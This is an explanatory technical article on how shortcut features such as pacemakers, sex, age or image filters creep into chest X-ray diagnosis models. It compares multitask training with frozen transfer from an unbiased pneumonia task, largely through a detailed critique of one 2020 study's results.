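# Multitask training and transfer from an unbiased task as ways to keep shortcuts out of clinical models

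## What is a shortcut in a clinical model, and how could an unbiased second task keep it out?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a model's training data but not in the population where doctors will use the model. A neural network trained to diagnose disease from medical images can learn shortcuts because it picks up whichever features best predict the diagnosis in its training data, and some of those features have nothing to do with the disease. Pacemakers are a standard example. In some hospital records, patients with a pacemaker are far more likely than others to have heart failure, and the device is easy to find on a chest X-ray. A network can score well on those records by finding the pacemaker and ignoring the heart and lungs, but it will then do badly in any population where the device and the disease go together less often.

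Two of the proposed remedies add a second diagnosis whose labels are not linked to the pacemaker. In multitask training, one network learns both diagnoses together from shared features. In frozen transfer, the network learns its features on the second diagnosis alone. Those features then stay fixed, and only a final layer, which combines them, is trained on the heart-failure data.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). When every enlarged heart in the training data came with a pacemaker, the model scored 0.98 on test images with the same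 pattern and 0.58 on test images where pacemaker and disease were unrelated. A model trained on balanced data scored 0.72 and 0.73 on the same two tests. The first model therefore looks far better than the second if both are tested only on images that share the first model's training pattern. A weaker link between pacemaker and disease did much less harm. With pacemakers in three quarters of the enlarged-heart cases, the model scored 0.71 on the balanced test.

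Treatments are a common source of shortcuts because they follow the diagnosis. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) points out that popular chest X-ray collections often contain images taken after treatment. A model for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can therefore look for the chest drain used to treat it, and will be least reliable for patients who have not yet been treated. Image generators learn the same associations. When the generator in *PRISM* (2025) edited an enlarged heart out of an X-ray, it also erased the pacemaker, but it left the device in place when it edited out pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

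### When a correlation is a shortcut

The target task is the diagnosis to be predicted, and attribute b is a property that accompanies it, such as a pacemaker, the patient's age or sex, the make of the scanner or the setting of a noise filter. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, define skew as a difference in how common the disease is among patients with and without the attribute. Skew arises without anyone planning it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, counted the images from each make of scanner in PadChest, a Spanish collection. In their training set, 219 of 34,439 images from Philips machines were labelled pneumothorax, compared with 29 of 34,683 from a second manufacturer's machines. The Philips rate was nearly eight times as high, although the make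 of the scanner does not affect the lungs.

Skew alone does not make a shortcut, though. Older adults are generally at greater risk of pneumonia, as Jabbour and colleagues note, and a model that uses age may perform better. Shortcuts come from correlations that are specific to one dataset. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) distinguishes correlations between disease and sex that have biological causes from those that result from how a study selected its patients. The training data can look identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how patients came to be in the dataset and some idea of where doctors will use the model.

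A second distinction is between the attributes a network encodes and those it uses. An image classifier's encoder, which holds nearly all the parameters, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Its head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into a prediction for one task. An attribute is encoded if it can be read from the features, and used if the prediction depends on it.

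Models encode an attribute much more often than they use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) took an encoder trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new head to predict the patient's race. The head reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. But an encoder trained only on everyday photographs did about as well (0.77 to 0.79), and even an encoder with random weights beat chance. A model can use an attribute only if its features encode it, but finding the attribute there doesn't show that the model uses it. Encoding still matters in practice for frozen transfer, because the new head can use only what the encoder already encodes.

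### Two ways to train with a second task

The second diagnosis is the source task. It is unbiased if its labels are uncorrelated with attribute b in its own data. If the target is heart failure, pneumonia is a natural source task, because clinicians look for fluid in the lungs when diagnosing either. It would be unbiased if pneumonia were equally common in patients with and without pacemakers.

Write θ for the parameters of the encoder, w_s for those of the source head and w_t for those of the target head. Each task has a loss, L_s or L_t, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. Multitask training minimises the sum of the two losses over everything at once:

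minimise over θ, w_s and w_t: L_s(w_s, θ) + L_t(w_t, θ)

Frozen transfer splits the work into two stages:

stage 1, minimise over θ and w_s: L_s(w_s, θ)

stage 2, minimise over w_t alone: L_t(w_t, θ), with θ fixed at its value from stage 1

The source head w_s has no further use after stage 1, and one discards it.

The schemes differ in which parameters the confounded labels, here the heart-failure labels, can change. In multitask training they can change both the target head and the encoder. Each training step updates θ using the sum of the two losses' gradients, so if a pacemaker detector would lower L_t, the heart-failure gradient pushes the encoder towards building one. In frozen transfer the same labels can change only w_t, which for DenseNet-121, the network that Jabbour and colleagues used, holds the weights of a linear layer over 1,024 features. In full fine-tuning, which starts from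 a pretrained network and updates every layer on the target task, the confounded labels can again change the whole encoder.

Multitask training is meant to make the shared features serve a second task that the shortcut doesn't help with. A feature that responds to fluid in the lungs lowers both losses, while a pacemaker detector lowers only one, so the optimiser should favour the fluid feature. This is a guess, because the summed loss doesn't rule out an encoder that keeps some features for pneumonia and others for pacemakers, and joint training can fail in this way.

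The argument for frozen transfer is stronger. An encoder trained without the heart-failure labels was not rewarded for detecting pacemakers, and the head cannot use a feature that the encoder does not supply. But the encoder trained on photographs was not rewarded for representing race either, and race could still be predicted from its features. Freezing the encoder also has a drawback, because stage 2 cannot add features that are useful for heart failure but were not useful for pneumonia. For example, an enlarged heart is a sign of heart failure, whereas pneumonia shows mainly in the texture of the lungs. Experiments are needed to tell whether the benefit outweighs the drawback, and Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried both schemes on the same patients.

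The two schemes also differ in the data they require. Multitask training needs the images and labels for both tasks together during training, while frozen transfer needs only θ from the first task. One hospital can train a pneumonia model and send its parameters to a second hospital, which fits the heart-failure head on its own patients, and neither has to share its X-rays. The second hospital does not need to know which attribute skews its own data, but it must trust that the source labels were unbiased, because it does not receive the records used to train the parameters.

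Fitting a head to someone else's frozen encoder is now one of several routine ways to use a medical foundation model, which is pretrained on broad data for reuse across many tasks. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies of how researchers adapt such models. They found no consistent ranking among keeping the pretrained weights frozen, updating some of them and updating all of them. They compared performance in general, so their review does not show which option best resists a shortcut.

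### Why not simply balance the data?

Balancing the training data works well where it is possible. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images selected so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. On a test set with the correlation reversed, the ordinary model scored an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Oversampling the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training raised the score to 0.84.

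Oversampling needs enough patients in every combination of label and attribute, and a reliable record of the attribute for each image. Clinical datasets often lack these. PadChest has 29 pneumothorax images from one make of scanner and 219 from the other. Balancing them would mean repeating each of the 29 between seven and eight times, which adds no new patients, or discarding most of the 219. If a combination is empty, there is nothing to resample. In the NIH chest X-rays, another large public collection, people have annotated drains by hand only in patients with pneumothorax, so Pedersen and colleagues had to rely on automatic labels for everyone else. They checked five images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

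The difficulty grows with the number of attributes. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) stress in *MIMM-X* that several spurious correlations can coexist in the same medical images. Five yes-or-no attributes and one yes-or-no diagnosis make 64 combinations to fill with examples. Jabbour and colleagues add that a developer may not know in advance how common the disease is at each hospital, and may have a trained model but not the data used to train it.

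### How to tell whether a model uses the shortcut

Suppose 100 of 200 patients have heart failure, and 90 of those 100 have a pacemaker, compared with 10 of the other 100. A model that predicts heart failure for every patient with a pacemaker, and for no one else, is right about 180 patients, an accuracy of 90%. If pacemakers were equally common in both groups, the same model would be right half the time. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) describes a similar case with scanner manufacturers, in which performance is perfect in training but falls to 50% when manufacturer and disease are uncorrelated.

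So the test data must break the link between attribute b and the label. We can then score the same predictions twice, as Jabbour and colleagues did. The AUROC against the disease measures how well the model diagnoses, and the AUROC against b measures how closely its predictions follow the attribute. The model that only reports the pacemaker gets 0.5 against heart failure and 1.0 against the pacemaker, and a perfect heart-failure model gets the reverse. By contrast, among the original 200 patients, even the perfect model would score 0.9 against the pacemaker because the disease and the device occur together.

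Comparing a model's scores on the ordinary and balanced test sets can fail to reveal a shortcut. Müller and Berens's ordinary model scored 0.79 on both the original CheXpert test set and a balanced version, but 0.46 on the reversed set. Their rebalanced model, trained on less skewed data, scored 0.88 on the balanced images, which showed that the ordinary model was performing worse on them than it could have.

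Average accuracy can also hide failures. Worst-group accuracy can reveal them because it is the accuracy in whichever combination of label and attribute the model handles worst. The pacemaker reporter is right for 90% of the original 200 patients but wrong for every heart-failure patient without a pacemaker, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The measure needs enough patients in each group. Only four PadChest test images from the second manufacturer's machines showed a pneumothorax, which is too few to say much about that group.

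Many studies instead report separate AUROCs for patients with and without the attribute. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without. Their own 2026 test of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text, gave 0.840 and 0.812. The smaller gap is encouraging, but it does not rule out a shortcut. If a drain raises every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking within each group and its AUROC stay the same, but a single decision threshold produces extra false alarms in patients with drains and extra missed cases in those without. Glocker and colleagues saw a similar pattern across racial groups, with similar AUROCs but shifted error rates at a fixed threshold. Part of the shift came from the test data, since for the label "no finding" it largely disappeared once they resampled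 the test set to equalise race, age and disease frequency.

Weng and colleagues treat any gap in AUROC as only an indicator, because it cannot show which of two correlated attributes a model relies on, such as a pacemaker and a text marker that tends to appear in the same images. For a more direct test, they edit the pacemaker into or out of an X-ray and measure how much the predicted probability changes. The average change was 0.36 for the model trained on fully skewed data and 0.12 for the model trained on balanced data. The 0.12 is hard to interpret because an image generator can alter signs of the disease along with the device, much as *PRISM* removed the device along with the disease.

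## Which strategy did better when both were tried on the same chest X-rays?

Frozen transfer did better overall, but the one study to try both strategies on the same patients was too small to show how much better. Jabbour and colleagues used each strategy to train a network to diagnose heart failure, and tested the networks against eight attributes that could serve as shortcuts. Frozen transfer had the higher AUROC for five, multitask training was slightly ahead for two, and they tied on race.

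### The patients and the planted shortcuts

The study used data from 1,296 patients admitted to a large acute-care hospital in 2017 and 2018. All had developed acute hypoxemic respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. The most common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Doctors find these hard to tell apart and often start patients on the wrong treatment, so a model that could accurately identify the cause from an X-ray would be useful.

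At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays and rated every diagnosis from 1 (very likely) to 4 (very unlikely). The average rating, thresholded at 2.5, became the label. This is slower and more careful than using software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, as the large public collections do. Heart failure was the target task and pneumonia the source task.

Jabbour and colleagues used five patient properties as attribute b: an age of 63 or over (63 was the median), female sex, a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, Black race, and a pacemaker. For each one, they built a training set in which the attribute and heart failure coincided perfectly. For age, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. They excluded everyone who broke the pattern, which left 528 patients for training and 139 for validation. They used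 the same test set of 111 patients for all five attributes, and heart failure was uncorrelated with any of them in that set.

The shortcut was perfectly correlated with the diagnosis in the Michigan training sets, which is a harsher condition than most hospitals' records present. A network that diagnosed heart failure from age alone would have made no mistakes in training. Jabbour and colleagues chose the learning rate and momentum by the AUROC on validation patients with the same correlation, so a setting that encouraged the shortcut looked at least as good as one that did not.

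Leaving patients out gives each attribute a different training set, with a different number of patients and a different share of heart failure. To hold the patients constant, Jabbour and colleagues also made three synthetic shortcuts by processing the images. They used a Gaussian filter, a slight blur common in image processing because it reduces noise, and tied its strength to the diagnosis. Any patient's X-ray can go through either version of the filter, so no one has to be left out of the training set.

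The strength of the blur depends on the filter's standard deviation. Jabbour and colleagues chose three pairs of values by trial, according to how well a network could tell the two values in a pair apart. The values differ by 0.1 in every pair, and the pairs are named only for how easily a network could distinguish them, with 0.4 and 0.5 as the easy shortcut, 0.1 and 0.2 as the moderate one, and 0.3 and 0.4 as the difficult one.

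### How easily a network can read each attribute

A network can exploit an attribute only if it can be detected in the X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict the attributes themselves, using X-rays from their own patients and from two large public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Attribute | Michigan patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
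|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BMI of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Age (63 or over; 60 or over in MIMIC-CXR) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Race | 0.66 | – | – |
| Medicaid insurance | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |
| Easy filter | 0.98 | – | – |
| Moderate filter | 0.85 | – | – |
| Difficult filter | 0.73 | – | – |

People have difficulty telling a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, yet the networks did so almost without error. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions of sex highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. For age, the maps highlighted bones and joints, which suggests that the network was detecting bone density.

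Some of the weaker results may arise because one attribute is a proxy for another. In MIMIC-CXR, age alone predicts Medicaid insurance with an AUROC of 0.70, the same as the network's score. In the Michigan data, age alone predicts race with an AUROC of 0.61, close to the network's 0.66.

The low Michigan scores for age and race probably also reflect the small number of patients. Fewer than 1,000 were available for training, and only 9% were Black. Networks trained on the much larger public collections predicted age far better, and Glocker and colleagues later did much better on race. A score of 0.66 therefore reflects the limits of training on a small dataset more than the information in the images.

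### How much harm the skew did

Jabbour and colleagues next compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on about the same number of patients without the skew. Skewing the training data by sex lowered the AUROC for heart failure on the Michigan test set from 0.81 to 0.66. The 0.66 does not match their full results, which list 0.59 or 0.71 for a sex-skewed network, depending on its pretraining. The public collections have no label for heart failure, so the researchers used pneumonia as the target for those. The same skew lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert.

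The MIMIC-CXR result also shows that collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The sex-skewed training set had 16,641 examples, about 35 times as many as the Michigan set, and the network still scored barely above chance.

To judge whether a difference between two networks was dependable, Jabbour and colleagues resampled the test patients 1,000 times and reported the share of resamples in which the difference changed sign as a p-value. A value near zero means the difference almost never reversed. On the Michigan patients, the harm from skew was clear for sex (0.02), BMI (0.03), race (0.00), the moderate filter (0.00) and the easy filter (0.01), but not for age (0.20), the difficult filter (0.23) or pacemakers (0.70). Comparing two remedies on those last three reveals little about shortcuts, because skew did no detectable harm there for a remedy to reduce.

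The pacemaker result looks surprising, since the network could detect the device with an AUROC of 0.97. But only about 5% of the 757 patients in that training set, or roughly 38 people, had heart failure, and Jabbour and colleagues point to the small number of cases and the wide error bars. The result is weak evidence that pacemakers are harmless as shortcuts, especially since Weng and colleagues later measured a large drop in performance with them on CheXpert.

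### Five ways to train the same network

The comparison included the two remedies and three other schemes. All five used DenseNet-121 and started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

Direct training started from those weights and updated every layer on the skewed heart-failure data. Full fine-tuning did the same after an extra stage of pretraining, in which the network learned to predict all 14 labels supplied with MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. A third network had the same pretraining but then kept its encoder fixed and learned only a new head for heart failure. Its features are generic in the sense that nobody chose the 14 labels to be free of the shortcut.

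Frozen transfer added a stage between pretraining on public X-rays and training on the heart-failure labels. In this stage, Jabbour and colleagues trained every layer of the network to diagnose pneumonia in the Michigan patients, using data without the skew. They then froze the encoder and fit a head to the heart-failure labels. Multitask training used the same pneumonia and heart-failure diagnoses, but trained the network on both at once.

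The generic labels are not unbiased. Jabbour and colleagues calculated the rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, between each of the 14 labels and the patients' attributes. Pleural effusion correlated with age at 0.24 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.18 in CheXpert, and cardiomegaly at 0.22 and 0.19. Pneumonia itself correlated with age at 0.10 and 0.04. Nearly every label had a statistically significant correlation with age, with pneumothorax the exception in both collections. (In MIMIC-CXR they could not calculate the figure for "no finding", because every recorded value was positive.)

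Correlations with sex were much smaller. The largest was -0.07, for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in MIMIC-CXR, and many were at or near zero. Correlations with insurance and marital status were no larger. So generic pretraining pushes a network somewhat toward representing age, beyond whatever the diseases require, but very little toward representing sex.

### The results

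The table shows the AUROC for heart failure on test data without the skew, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the two remedies. Jabbour and colleagues do not report the last row, which is an unweighted mean of the rounded scores above it.

| Attribute tied to heart failure | Direct training | Full fine-tuning | Multitask training | Frozen generic features | Frozen transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
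| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 (0.64–0.86) | 0.78 | 0.84 (0.73–0.92) |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.52–0.77) | 0.72 | 0.73 (0.62–0.83) |
| BMI | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 | 0.78 (0.66–0.87) |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 (0.74–0.90) | 0.82 | 0.82 (0.72–0.89) |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.87 (0.79–0.93) | 0.82 | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) |
| Difficult filter | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.78 | 0.82 (0.75–0.87) |
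| Moderate filter | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 (0.60–0.78) | 0.68 | 0.74 (0.66–0.81) |
| Easy filter | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 (0.50–0.67) | 0.65 | 0.69 (0.61–0.76) |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Frozen transfer did better than multitask training by 0.08 for age, sex and BMI, by 0.05 for the moderate filter and by 0.11 for the easy filter. Multitask training did better by 0.01 for pacemakers and by 0.02 for the difficult filter.

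In their abstract, Jabbour and colleagues report a rise for age from 0.66 with direct training to 0.84 with frozen transfer. Those two networks differ in three ways, and the columns between them show the effect of each change. Pretraining on public X-rays raised the score from 0.66 to 0.71, freezing the encoder raised it to 0.78, and the pneumonia stage to 0.84.

Pretraining accounts for most of the average gain across the eight attributes. It raised the mean score from 0.58 to 0.71, while freezing and the pneumonia stage added about 0.04 each. For pacemakers, pretraining alone raised the score from 0.55 to 0.81. A network that starts from photographs and sees a few hundred X-rays may do badly simply because it has learned little about X-rays, whether or not there is a shortcut. So direct training is a poor baseline for judging a remedy, and full fine-tuning is a better one.

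The benefit of the pneumonia stage also has two possible causes. Its labels were free of the skew, and its patients came from the target population. Jabbour and colleagues attribute the gain over generic features to the patients, since those with respiratory failure are generally sicker than those in the public collections. The results across attributes are consistent with the labels helping too. The pneumonia stage added 0.06 for age, which correlates with the generic labels, but only 0.01 for sex, which hardly correlates with them. However, the intervals are about 0.2 wide, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

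Multitask training also helped, with a mean of 0.74, almost the same as frozen generic features. It beat full fine-tuning for six of the eight attributes. The exceptions were sex (0.65 against 0.71) and the easy filter (0.58 against 0.59), two of the attributes a network can detect most reliably from an X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues think the shared encoder still learned shortcut features for the heart-failure head alongside the features it needed for pneumonia.

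### How closely the predictions followed the attribute

For three attributes, Jabbour and colleagues also measured how well the heart-failure predictions matched the attribute. A score of about 0.5 would mean that the network did not use the attribute.

| AUROC against the attribute | Age | Sex | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
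| Frozen generic features | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Frozen transfer | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Frozen transfer lowered the scores, but they stayed well above 0.5. When the training data were skewed on sex, its predictions still separated women from men better (AUROC 0.84) than they separated patients with heart failure from those without it (0.73). Frozen generic features followed sex somewhat less closely (0.79), so the pneumonia stage did not reduce reliance on every attribute. Jabbour and colleagues could not calculate the same figures for race and pacemakers because the test set had too few relevant cases.

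The paper gives no such scores for multitask training, so we can only infer that the multitask model used the shortcut from its lower AUROC for heart failure. The lower AUROC could have other causes, such as interference between the two tasks during training.

Comparing the filters gets around this gap, because the patients and their diagnoses are the same for all three and only the amount of blur differs. A network that scores much worse with the easy filter than with the difficult one has most likely learned to detect the filter. Between the difficult filter and the easy one, the score for multitask training fell by 0.26 (from 0.84 to 0.58) and the score for full fine-tuning fell by 0.24 (from 0.83 to 0.59). Both schemes with frozen encoders fell by 0.13, generic features from 0.78 to 0.65 and frozen transfer from 0.82 to 0.69.

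Scores fell about twice as much under the schemes that let the heart-failure labels change the encoder as under those that did not, and joint training with pneumonia gave no visible protection against the easy filter. This is the study's best evidence that multitask training used the shortcut and that freezing the encoder blocked part of it, but there is still considerable uncertainty. Each score has a margin of about 0.05 to 0.09 either way, so a difference between two drops could be off by more than 0.1.

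### How firmly the study favours freezing

Five wins in seven untied comparisons would not be remarkable by themselves, since a fair coin lands heads at least five times in seven tosses 23% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because the five patient attributes share one test set of 111 people.

The confidence intervals for frozen transfer and multitask training overlap for all five patient attributes. The differences could still be real, and because both networks were tested on the same patients, a paired test could have been more sensitive than comparing separate intervals. Jabbour and colleagues used a paired test to compare frozen transfer with direct training and got a p-value of 0.00 for every attribute, but they report no p-value for frozen transfer against multitask training.

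If the two scores for each attribute varied independently, the published intervals would give a rough standard error of 0.07 for the difference of 0.08 on age, and 0.06 for the difference of 0.11 on the easy filter. Only the easy filter's difference is close to the usual threshold of two standard errors, though a paired test might bring one or two more attributes close to it.

Some of the training sets had very few patients with heart failure. The set for age had the most, about 137 of 528 (26%), and those for sex and BMI had around 60 each. The set for race had only about seven of 679 (1%), and its validation set had perhaps three or four more, which is too few to choose a learning rate reliably. The tie on race, where both remedies scored 0.82, is therefore not good evidence that they work equally well.

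Frozen transfer beat multitask training on the five attributes whose shortcuts appeared to do the most harm. Full fine-tuning roughly shows how much each shortcut harms a pretrained network that has no protection. It scored 0.71 or less for those five, which were age, sex, BMI and the moderate and easy filters. For race, pacemakers and the difficult filter, full fine-tuning scored between 0.78 and 0.83, and the two strategies tied or nearly tied. This pattern would be expected if freezing helps by blocking shortcuts. However, nobody predicted it in advance, and it is based on only eight attributes.

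A more serious difficulty is that Jabbour and colleagues do not say whether the multitask network was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, as the frozen transfer network was. They say that the multitask network had the same DenseNet-121 architecture and that all their models began from ImageNet weights. If that network had the pretraining, its mean of 0.74 is a modest improvement on the 0.71 of full fine-tuning, and the gap between it and frozen transfer fairly reflects the difference between the two schemes. If it did not, joint training raised the mean from 0.58 to 0.74, which would be impressive, and frozen transfer did better with the help of a large amount of extra data that had nothing to do with freezing.

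The scores suggest that the multitask models were pretrained. With pacemakers and with the difficult filter, multitask training scored 0.87 and 0.84, close to full fine-tuning (0.81 and 0.83) and far above direct training (0.55 and 0.62). Without pretraining, the pneumonia labels of a few hundred patients would have had to produce that whole gain over direct training. This evidence is circumstantial, so the study's central comparison still depends on a detail that the reader has to guess.

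The comparison also covers only one version of multitask training, in which the losses are added with equal weight. Giving pneumonia more weight would have made the model rely more on features that serve both tasks, but would have somewhat reduced its performance on heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues focused mostly on frozen transfer and included multitask training in an appendix for completeness.

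### Letting more of the network change

If freezing works by keeping the heart-failure labels away from the encoder, training more of the encoder on those labels should bring the shortcut back. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on the DenseNet-121 that had already been trained to detect pneumonia. Most of its layers are in four groups called dense blocks. They first fitted the head alone, then repeated the second stage while also tuning the last block, the last two, the last three and finally the whole network.

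Performance on the test set mostly fell as more blocks were tuned. This is a cleaner test of freezing than the comparison with multitask training, because every version had the same pretraining and pneumonia stage and differed only in how many blocks were tuned on the heart-failure labels.

For some attributes, the decline reversed at the end, and the network did better with every layer tuned than with three blocks tuned. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that the larger number of parameters needed longer training. They plotted training and validation scores for the moderate filter over about a dozen passes through the data, and the fully tuned network was slower to fit the training set. If they are right, it had not yet learned the shortcut as thoroughly, and longer training would have lowered its score. They did not run the longer training, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is correct,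 the score for full fine-tuning depends on when training stops, so any single score is less informative.

### Skewing the source task

The main experiments assume that the source task is completely unbiased, which a hospital can rarely guarantee. Jabbour and colleagues relaxed this assumption by varying the correlation between pneumonia and the filter from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while heart failure remained perfectly correlated with the filter in its own training data.

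When the source task was slightly skewed, frozen transfer still beat both full fine-tuning and frozen generic features for the easy and moderate filters. As the correlation approached -1 or 1, its score fell close to that of direct training, but never below it. A negative correlation does as much damage as a positive one because the encoder learns to detect the filter in either case, and the new head can reverse the sign.

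With the difficult filter, the skew in the source task made little difference. Every scheme except direct training performed about equally well regardless of the correlation. This agrees with the earlier results, in which the difficult filter did no clear harm.

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that a source task need only be approximately unbiased. They suggest this may also explain why pretraining on the public collections helped, even though many of their labels correlate with age. Their evidence comes from an artificial attribute that affects the whole image uniformly. They did not repeat the test with age or sex, which show in the anatomy and may be harder to separate from signs of disease.

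### Errors in the filter results

In the published table of AUROCs against the filter, the values for direct training are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.69 for the difficult, moderate and easy filters. These values and their confidence intervals are identical to those for frozen transfer in the table of AUROCs for heart failure, so the two rows cannot both be right. Someone probably copied the wrong row. The true values are missing, so no usable numbers support the claim that frozen transfer followed the filter less closely than direct training did.

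The rest of that table is puzzling too. Full fine-tuning scores 0.81 against the difficult filter and 0.64 against the easy one, although one would expect a network to follow the easier filter more closely. A network trained only to detect the difficult filter reached just 0.73. These figures also conflict with the heart-failure scores, which fell as the filter became easier to detect. The heart-failure scores agree with the general result that skew harms performance, and they deserve more weight.

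The other error is in the p-values for frozen transfer against direct training, which are given as 0.77 for the difficult filter, 0.24 for the moderate and 0.00 for the easy. By the method that Jabbour and colleagues describe, 0.77 would mean that direct training did better in 77% of the resamples. But with the difficult filter, direct training scored 0.62 and frozen transfer 0.82, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals for the moderate filter (0.43 to 0.60 and 0.66 to 0.81) do not overlap either. The p-values may be for a different pair of models.

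Neither error affects the comparison between frozen transfer and multitask training. But that comparison appears in the same appendix, and given the study's size, a misprint of a few hundredths could change the result.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of this comparison or any other study, medical or otherwise, that trains both strategies on the same skewed data and compares the results. The evidence for preferring one strategy to the other is therefore six years old and comes from one hospital, one pair of diseases and one architecture.

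Jabbour and colleagues list further limits. They could study only the attributes for which they had records, they introduced only one shortcut at a time, and they relied on two diagnoses that share visible signs. Joint training could do better if the source task had less in common with the target.

The comparison could be repeated on public data. Jabbour and colleagues tried the remedies only on the Michigan patients, but they had already shown that skew on sex, age, insurance or marital status severely harms models trained on MIMIC-CXR, where training sets can be more than ten times as large. They have released their code, and after publication they added a script that links the MIMIC-CXR images to patient records in a companion database, MIMIC-IV, so that others can extract the attributes and recreate more of the experiments.

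## Why can a network trained jointly on both tasks still learn the shortcut?

A jointly trained network can still learn the shortcut because the second task does nothing to remove it. A feature that detects pacemakers doesn't help diagnose pneumonia, but the pneumonia head can give it a weight of zero. The heart-failure head can still use it as freely as it would in a network trained for heart failure alone. Jabbour and colleagues expected this before they ran their comparison, noting that nothing forces a multitask model to share information between its tasks.

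### Two minima side by side

Suppose the encoder has a feature z that responds to pacemakers, and a head multiplies it by a weight v. Take a patient whose true label is y (1 for disease, 0 for no disease) and whose predicted probability of disease is p. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the gradients are:

gradient with respect to the feature z: (p − y) × v

gradient with respect to the weight v: (p − y) × z

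The pneumonia loss can change the encoder's pacemaker detector only through the gradient for z, which has v, the pneumonia head's weight on z, as a factor. In the source data, pacemakers are unrelated to pneumonia, so any weight on z adds noise to the pneumonia predictions and raises the loss. Training therefore brings v to zero. The gradient for z is then also zero, however large the prediction errors are, so the pneumonia loss has no further effect on the pacemaker detector.

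As long as the heart-failure head's v is zero, the network underestimates heart failure in target-data patients with a pacemaker and overestimates it in the rest. The average of (p − y) × z is therefore not zero, so v grows. The gradient for z is then no longer zero, and the encoder learns to detect pacemakers better.

The minimum of the summed loss leads to the same conclusion. Write L_s* for the lowest loss that a network of this design can reach on pneumonia alone, and L_t* for the lowest it can reach on heart failure alone. Whatever the parameters,

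L_s + L_t ≥ L_s* + L_t*

If the encoder has enough capacity for the features that both solutions need, one network can minimize both losses at once, and the minimum of their sum is L_s* + L_t*, where L_s* and L_t* are the minimum of each loss on its own. Every network that reaches this sum has L_s = L_s* and L_t = L_t*, because neither loss can go lower. A perfectly trained multitask network therefore fits the skewed heart-failure data as well as a perfectly trained network that learned only the heart-failure task. If no network can fit the data that well without using the pacemaker, every network at the joint minimum uses it.

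The same reasoning holds for any positive weights on the two losses. Giving the pneumonia loss more weight can help only if the encoder lacks the capacity to learn both sets of features, or if training stops before reaching the minimum.

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyzes linear regression in which a shared matrix turns each input into r numbers, and each task combines those numbers with its own weights. It proves that if r is at least the number of tasks, there is an optimum at which every task has exactly the solution it would have had alone. The shared matrix can store each task's solution as one column, and each task's weights can pick out its own column. Two tasks need two columns, and DenseNet-121 has 1,024 features. The paper extends the result to a model with a single nonlinear layer, so applying it to a deep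 image network is an extrapolation.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how strong the pull of a shortcut can be. Half the patients in the target data have heart failure. A clinical sign, c, agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of patients, and the attribute, s, agrees in 95%. (Here s stands for the shortcut, not for the source task as in L_s.) Among patients with the same diagnosis, c and s are independent. Each equals +1 when it points to heart failure and −1 when it points away from it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of heart failure are

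1.39 × c + 2.94 × s

because ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A linear head can represent this formula exactly, so these weights minimise the target loss. The weight on s is more than twice the weight on c, so s decides the prediction whenever they disagree.

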